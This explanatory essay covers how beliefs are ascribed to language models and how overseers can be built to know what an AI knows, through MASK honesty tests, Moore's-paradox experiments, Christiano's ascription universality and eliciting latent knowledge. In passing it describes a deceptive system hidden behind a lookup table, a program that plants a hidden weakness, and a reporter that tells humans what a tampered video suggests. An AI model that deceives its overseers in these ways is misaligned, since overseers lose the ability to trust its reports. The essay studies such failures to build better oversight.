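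Role-play makes it harder to tell what a model believes. In one prompt from MASK, a set of tests for honesty, the model is a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all the documents were secure, which contradicted the facts in the prompt, and MASK would label this dishonest. But Gemini also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, most rated them much less plausible than prompts from actual users. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models more suspicious.

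A model may also give a wrong answer to refuse a request rather than to deceive. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would not have revealed this. Smith and colleagues think it was more likely trying to refuse the request while still obeying the instruction to give a letter.

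Their argument is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results. They accept that when a model has no reason to deceive, we can treat its beliefs as its disposition to answer consistently. In Smolin and Wilder's cases, the model has no such reason. Even in Werewolf, it takes the viewpoint of a player who isn't a werewolf, and the prompt describes the question as being for analysis. We don't yet know whether one hidden number would predict a model's answers as well if the model had a reason to deceive.

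### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. McCarthy's rule that a machine's assertions should be among its beliefs relies on the same connection between assertion and belief. Under that rule, a machine that asserted Moore's sentence would believe that it was raining and also believe that it didn't believe this.

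Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise the problem with asserting something while denying belief in it. They gave each of 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", three endings: "but I don't believe that" (the Moorean sentence), "but that's okay" (the ordinary sentence) and "but it isn't" (the contradiction). They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradiction least often, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the Moorean sentence, or inserting other material in the middle, generally didn't make the models accept it more often.

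In a second test, Robin reads the statement aloud from a worksheet in class and then adds a comment. This should make the Moorean sentence acceptable, because someone who reads a line aloud needn't believe it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted each sentence in the classroom than when Robin asserted it.

| Sentence | Models reason first | Models answer at once |
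|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the statement on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, about something not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The models therefore responded to whether Robin was asserting the statement, not just to the form of the sentence or the classroom setting. But they might have done so by remembering a rule instead of reasoning about what Robin believes. To test this, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked the models what Robin would probably say in each. Separately, they asked which situations she might be in if she had said the Moorean sentence. A model that answers the second question by reasoning about Robin should choose only situations where it expects her to say that sentence.

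In one situation, Robin has seen that the gate is closed, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. Most models expected her to say that the gate isn't closed, and ruled out the Moorean sentence. Yet when they were told that she had said the Moorean sentence, they accepted this situation as a possible explanation. When the models reasoned first, they accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their own earlier answers had ruled out, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted between 2% and 34%.

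The models' written reasoning also suggests that they relied on a rule. When the models had no context, 70% of their arguments named Moore's paradox, or stated that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. None used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could properly assert. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so Zheng and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence.

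The experiment tests which beliefs models ascribe to Robin, so it doesn't show what the models themselves believe. It does show that a model can make sensible judgements about belief and assertion without a consistent picture of the speaker, so we shouldn't take a model's fluent talk about belief as evidence that its own assertions express beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's method avoids this problem because a model can do well on it without understanding the word "belief".

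### The model, the conversation or the character

Training gives a language model a fixed set of numbers, called weights, but the text of each conversation also affects the model's output. We could ascribe a belief to the trained model, to the model in one conversation, or to a character it plays.

Smolin and Wilder compared the first two options by having models reason about the same case several times. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to discuss questions such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, without asking for a number. They collected five discussions for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each discussion. In most domains, differences between discussions accounted for about half of the variation in the answers about a case. For example, the answers might be near 0.2 after one discussion and near 0.5 after another.

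They then collected all 16 answers after each discussion. Answers that followed the same discussion usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different ones, sometimes by a wide margin. Answers from a different discussion still helped with prediction, so conversations with the same model seem to share many beliefs. In the main experiment, the model reasoned afresh for each prompt, so some of its apparent inconsistency may have come from its beliefs changing as it reasoned, as people's do.

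A character's beliefs are harder to separate from the model's. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a language model from another company. When they then said it could stop role-playing and asked about itself, it usually still claimed to be Qwen. After the MASK prompts, the same request almost always led it to drop the character and identify itself as Gemini. It also dropped the act if the original prompt had told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, and that Gemini was neither lying nor acting.

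The researchers considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its prompt, but rejected this because Gemini gave up the pretence so easily when the prompt said "pretend". That isn't decisive, because an obedient model might treat "pretend" as a game that the user can end, and "you are Qwen" as an instruction that still applies.

If we ascribe beliefs to the trained model, Gemini has contradictory beliefs about its own identity. If we ascribe them to individual conversations, it believes it is Gemini in some and Qwen in others, much like Christiano's bilingual system. Smolin and Wilder's method offers a way to decide how finely to divide the model's beliefs. We could infer a model's credence about a patient from an ordinary conversation, then use it to predict the model's decisions when it plays a nervous junior doctor. If the predictions are accurate, we don't need to ascribe a separate set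 of beliefs to the doctor. If they fail, the doctor may have a different credence, or the same credence and a greater fear of missing a disease.

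## Reasoning without a single correct set of beliefs

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano considers every set of beliefs that any reasonable procedure would ascribe to a program, and asks whether an overseer is at least as well informed as each of them. He therefore doesn't have to choose between the beliefs of a trained model and those of a single conversation, and he does not claim that there is a unique answer to what even a person "really" believes. For example, if we can treat a chess engine either as trying to win or as trying to play like a person, the overseer has to know at least as much as the engine about both which moves win and which moves people make.

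### What it means to be better informed

We can't define "better informed" as "more accurate about everything". Suppose a die has landed on 4. Someone who hasn't seen it gives each number a credence of 1/6. Someone who learns that the number is even gives 2, 4 and 6 a credence of 1/3 each. The second person is better informed, but has a higher credence in the false claim that the die shows a 2.

Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the point of view of an observer, who has beliefs of their own. He represents a set of beliefs as a table that gives an expected value for every quantity. If a quantity is 1 when some claim is true and 0 when it is false, its expected value is the credence in that claim. Let E be the observer's table, E₁ the overseer's, and E₂ the one that an interpreter ascribes to a program. E₁ dominates E₂ from the observer's point of view if

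E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. "Bounded" means that X can't go beyond some fixed limits. Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about the two tables, such as "E₁ puts the chance of rain near 0.3 and E₂ puts it near 0.8", and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the observer's own estimate of X after learning this information. The right side is what the observer then expects E₁'s estimate to be. If the two sides are always equal, the observer defers to E₁ whatever they learn about either table.

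For example, suppose an observer has a credence of 0.5 that a shipment of fruit is contaminated. A program runs a test that is right 80% of the time. The overseer sees the result of that test and of another, independent one that is right 90% of the time. The program's test indicates contamination and the other doesn't. The program's credence in contamination is then 0.8, and by Bayes' rule the overseer's is

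(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.13 ≈ 0.31.

An observer who knows how the overseer and the program arrived at their numbers should adopt the overseer's 0.31 rather than the average of about 0.55, because the overseer has already taken the program's test into account.

The formula also holds if the observer hears only the program's 0.8. The observer's own estimate is then 0.8. The second test has a 74% chance of agreeing with the first, which would make the overseer's estimate 0.97, and a 26% chance of disagreeing, which would make it 0.31. The average of these two estimates, weighted by probability, is again 0.8.

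Now suppose the overseer sees only the second test, and so has a credence of 0.1. This test is more accurate than the program's, but the overseer no longer dominates the program. An observer who learned both credences, 0.8 and 0.1, would combine them into 0.31, so the program's credence carries information that the overseer lacks.

A nice property is roughly one that is simple to define and that we could confirm by checking finitely many table entries to limited accuracy. Christiano restricts Φ to such properties because X may itself be about the overseer. Suppose X is 1 if E₁'s estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An observer who learned that the estimate was exactly 0.4 would know that X was 1, and so couldn't defer to E₁. If the observer has only approximate information, E₁ may be able to avoid this problem with an estimate so close to 0.5 that the observer can't tell which side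 it is on. Christiano called the restriction the minimum plausible condition for avoiding such paradoxes, and he wasn't sure the definition was exactly right.

### Ascription universality

No single overseer can dominate every program, because there could always be a program with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, A[C], one for each program C. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, the beliefs that A[C] states dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

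The overseer A[C] depends only on the complexity of the program C in the idealised version, but can also examine C in the practical version. In both, Christiano wanted the overseer to be only slightly more powerful than the program. For some kinds of overseer, he hoped that one with a budget of kn could dominate one with a budget of n, for some constant k > 1. His candidates included debates between AI systems judged by a person, and large imaginary teams of people who split a question into smaller ones. He doubted that any of them would be universal without further mechanisms.

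Rohin Shah's 2020 summary of Christiano's posts in the Alignment Newsletter gives an example of how such an overseer could be used. Suppose a program trained to write original fiction copies a passage from an obscure book. The overseer might never find the book by itself, but if the program knows where the passage came from, a universal overseer knows too and can give the story a lower score.

The newsletter also explains why the overseer doesn't have to match lucky guesses. Nobody has proved whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We could write one program that believes P equals NP and another that believes it doesn't. One of them is right, but neither gives an observer any reason to change their mind, so an unsure overseer can still dominate both.

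### Why contradictory ascriptions do little harm

Dominance makes several of the earlier ambiguities irrelevant. Suppose we reverse the credences we ascribe to the fruit-testing program, so that its credence in contamination is 0.2 when its test indicates contamination and 0.8 when it doesn't. An observer who knows about the reversal learns as much from 0.2 as they would have from 0.8 originally. An overseer therefore dominates the reversed beliefs if and only if it dominates the original ones.

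The same is true of the woman with the umbrella. We get from the first explanation of her behaviour to the second by multiplying her odds of rain by 3.5, which turns a probability of 0.3 into 0.6. An observer who knows the conversion can always undo it. It also doesn't matter whether we enter a classifier's 0.9 in the table under "this is a dog" or "people would call this a dog". The observer sees the same 0.9 either way, and the overseer has to take account of whatever evidence it provides about both claims.

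Arbitrary fixed beliefs, such as the addition program's belief about what pleases God, are harmless because an observer learns nothing from being told about them. Christiano wrote that a program is hard to dominate only because it can do work that makes its beliefs accurate. For this reason, he could include a wide range of procedures and expected the crazier ascriptions to be easier to compete with.

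Because the interpreter no longer has to find the one correct set of beliefs, it matters less that many sets fit. This answers part of the objection that interpreters prescribe beliefs instead of discovering them. But a procedure isn't reasonable just because its results fit the program's behaviour. The procedure "ascribe to the program whatever is true" fits any behaviour, even a stone's, given a suitable account of how the program uses or ignores its beliefs. An observer would trust every entry in the resulting table, so only an omniscient overseer could dominate it.

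The word "reasonable" therefore has to exclude this procedure, and Christiano's informal test is that the ascription shouldn't do the hard work itself. Adam Shimi reads universality as a demand that the overseer understand everything the program knows, and he compares ascription with literary criticism. Umberto Eco held that an interpretation of a text is valid as long as the text doesn't refute it. Similarly, Shimi thinks the ascribed beliefs should explain the program without contradicting it. Omniscience would pass this test, so he adds that the beliefs shouldn't be stronger than the program justifies. Nobody has made this added condition precise.

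Shimi's word "understand" may also be too strong. If the overseer cut open the fruit and saw that it was clean, it would be better informed about the contamination even without knowing how the program's test worked. It would need to know more about the program only to answer questions about the program, such as whether the program would approve the next shipment.

The Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a program that answers "Yes" to everything, and says it would be unreasonable to conclude that the program believes Fermat's Last Theorem. Under dominance, this ascription need not be a problem, because the program would also have said "Yes" if asked whether the theorem was false. It becomes a problem only if an interpreter first works out which statements are true and then asks the program only about those.

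The problem of non-uniqueness returns in a milder form in the word "reasonable", because we have to decide which procedures to allow, though not which one is correct. Allowing a silly procedure does no harm, but allowing one that does the program's work itself makes universality harder or impossible to achieve. If we leave out a good procedure, the program may know something the overseer doesn't.

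### A forecaster that fills in a matrix

Christiano imagines a program that answers questions by deduction from axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer can follow the deductions, check that the axioms would have predicted past events, and accept the axioms for that reason.

He then describes a program whose reasoning looks nothing like ours. It predicts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a matrix, a square grid of numbers. It chooses the numbers that make the matrix's determinant as large as possible, subject to certain constraints, and returns the number in the top left corner. (The determinant is a single number calculated from all the entries. Christiano uses its logarithm, which is largest for the same matrix.)

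The constraints make sense if row i and column i both stand for event i. We can then read the entry in row i and column j as the credence that events i and j both happen, and a diagonal entry as the credence in a single event. If event i is certain, the entry for i and j must equal the credence in j alone. If i and j together imply k, the entry for i and j can't be larger than the entry for i and k. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, because the average of a square can't be negative.

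For a small example, suppose that the first event is a rise in the market, the second is a cut in interest rates by the central bank, and the third is something certain, with a credence of 1. Suppose also that a cut would guarantee a rise. Let p be the credence in a rise and q the credence in a cut. Since a cut implies a rise, the credence that both happen is also q. The determinant is then

(1 − p) × (p − q) × q.

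These three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3. This gives p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, and the program fills in the matrix as follows.

| | Market rises | Bank cuts rates | Certain event |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Market rises** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Bank cuts rates** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Certain event** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The program returns 2/3. We could also say that it gives a rate cut a credence of 1/3, but only because we have labelled the rows, and the program contains no labels. The second row could equally stand for "the market rises by more than 1%", which also guarantees a rise and would give the same matrix. In a larger matrix, constraints would link this row to many others, perhaps about exchange rates or mortgages, and fewer events would satisfy them all.

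A guess about what the rows mean is another bridging hypothesis, like the one that links simulated atoms to people. Christiano asks when a Bayesian, someone who updates their credences by Bayes' rule, would accept such a guess. If the program has predicted the market well for years, the Bayesian will come to believe that its predictions are good. That belief implies nothing about interest rates. But the claim that such an elaborate program predicts well is complicated, so it starts with a low credence, and a simpler explanation of the program's success could end up with a higher one.

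One explanation is that these constraints, together with this way of choosing numbers, happen to produce good forecasts. Another is that the rows stand for particular events, and that matrices with large determinants describe how those events tend to occur. The second explains why the constraints hold as well as why the forecasts are good. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to list the constraints without explaining them, but only 2,000 bits to state what each row stands for, after which the constraints follow from facts the Bayesian already knows. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting credence, and the hypotheses are otherwise equally long, the second starts with 2^3000 times the credence of the first. A labelling that needed an exception for every constraint would not have this advantage.

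If two labellings do about equally well, a Bayesian can split their credence between them and treat the choice of interpretation as ordinary uncertainty.

Christiano hoped that the Bayesian would accept a labelling exactly when we would accept it after thinking it over, but he had no proof and called the discussion speculative. He chose this program partly because there is an argument that its matrix should contain accurate beliefs, but he didn't think an overseer could count on finding such arguments. The argument might be much longer than the program or much harder to find, and some methods may work without any clear argument in their favour. Without an argument, the overseer would have to learn what the numbers mean from the program's record of success.

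### Whose point of view

Dominance is relative to an observer, so observers may disagree about whether it holds. Christiano notes that a debate judged by him might be universal from his point of view, but one judged by Alice could be only if he thought she knew everything he knows. He also accepts that Google's engineers might trust an overseer that their users don't.

The overseer might also be persuasive but wrong. The Alignment Newsletter points out that the definition requires only that the observer trust the overseer, and the observer might do so because of convincing but invalid arguments. The condition is still stricter than it first appears, because the observer must still trust the overseer after learning any nice piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, not just given what the observer knows now.

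In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai asked what it means to "expect" that a program won't trick its overseer, and whether a probability above one half would be enough. Christiano replied that he wanted something much stronger than a fixed probability. If the program is doing something the overseer can't detect, that should be no evidence that something bad will happen. For example, if a program designs a computer with a hidden weakness that an attacker could really use, the overseer should know about the weakness. The program may still succeed by luck if it makes an assumption that seems silly to the overseer but turns out to be right.

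Wei Dai also questioned Christiano's suggestion that we might have to judge an overseer from the point of view of someone who knows less than we do. This could happen if the people inside the overseer saw only short, safe questions and so couldn't use everything they know. Wei Dai thought that we should by default not trust such a point of view over our own, and that Christiano had given no reason to do so. Christiano answered that someone should be fairly happy to learn that they would expect good results from an AI system if they didn't know much chemistry. The system might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but he thought that overall they should not expect a safety problem. His answer depends on how often the missing knowledge would matter, so it offers little reassurance about a system that works in a chemical plant. Christiano attributed the awkwardness to a deficient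 definition.

Another comment in the thread pointed out that the overseer can't know everything the observer knows. Suppose the observer has just thought of a number from 1 to 10, and it is 7. The observer's estimate of the number is 7, but the overseer can do no better than 5.5, so the formula fails. The comment proposed a weaker condition,

E[X | E₁[X]] = E[X | E₁[X], Φ(E₁, E₂)].

This means once the observer has heard the overseer's estimate of X, learning more about the two tables doesn't change the observer's mind. In the example, both sides equal 7, so the problem disappears.

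Christiano replied with a counterexample to the new condition too. In it, two boxes each contain either nothing or £1, and someone will win the contents of one of them. The overseer and the program know what is in both boxes, but not which one is the prize. The observer knows that the prize is the second box, but not what is in it. If the first box is empty and the second contains £1, the overseer estimates the prize at 50p. From this, the observer concludes that only one box contains £1, and also estimates 50p. If the observer then learns that the overseer's estimate for the second box is £1, their estimate of the prize rises to £1. The condition fails, although the program knows nothing that the overseer doesn't.

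Christiano hoped for a definition that didn't depend on an observer, probably one based on when a belief is justified. He noted that philosophers have long worked on similar problems without making enough progress for his purposes.

### What became of the definition

Christiano called his definition preliminary and expected it to change. No finished version seems to have replaced it, and he doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn it.

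In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger instead called a system ascription universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information, from our point of view, as the beliefs we could ascribe to it in any other way. Christiano thought this was probably a better approach in the long run, though harder to use in his own arguments. Hubinger's definition compares a system's stated beliefs with its own knowledge, so it tests whether the system is honest rather than whether its knowledge is superior.

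*What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* points out that a streetlight with a light sensor seems to pass Hubinger's test. If the lamp is on, we can ascribe to the streetlight the belief that it is dark, but nothing more informative. The streetlight has no hidden beliefs, but it could hardly oversee another program.

Hubinger considered replacing a deceptive system with a lookup table that gives the same answers. If we ascribe beliefs only by examining what happens inside a system, we find no deception in the table and may call it honest. He concluded that we also have to consider the beliefs of whatever produced the table. Training could cause the same problem in a neural network, which might give harmful answers without doing any of the reasoning that led to them.

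Christiano later approached the subject through a narrower problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the predictor must account for the tampering to predict the picture correctly, so it seems to know about the tampering. The aim is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from what the predictor knows.

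People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator reports what the predictor's information implies about the diamond, while the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person. This is the same ambiguity as between "this is a dog" and "people would call this a dog". Any mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center announced this work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

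The form of Christiano's equation also has a parallel in newer mathematical work. Under the law of iterated expectations, our estimate of a quantity should equal what we expect our estimate to be once we know more, as in the fruit example. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* looks for a version of this law for programs that use arguments to estimate quantities, such as the number of twin primes in a given range.

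In a talk called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the same title as the 2021 work, Christiano argued that it would help a great deal to elicit knowledge even if we could do so only in the most "straightforward" cases, where there is little doubt about what a model knows or how to describe it. We would then not have to consider every reasonable ascription. But even when we have little doubt that the predictor knows about the camera, we may not know how to train the direct translator instead of the human simulator.
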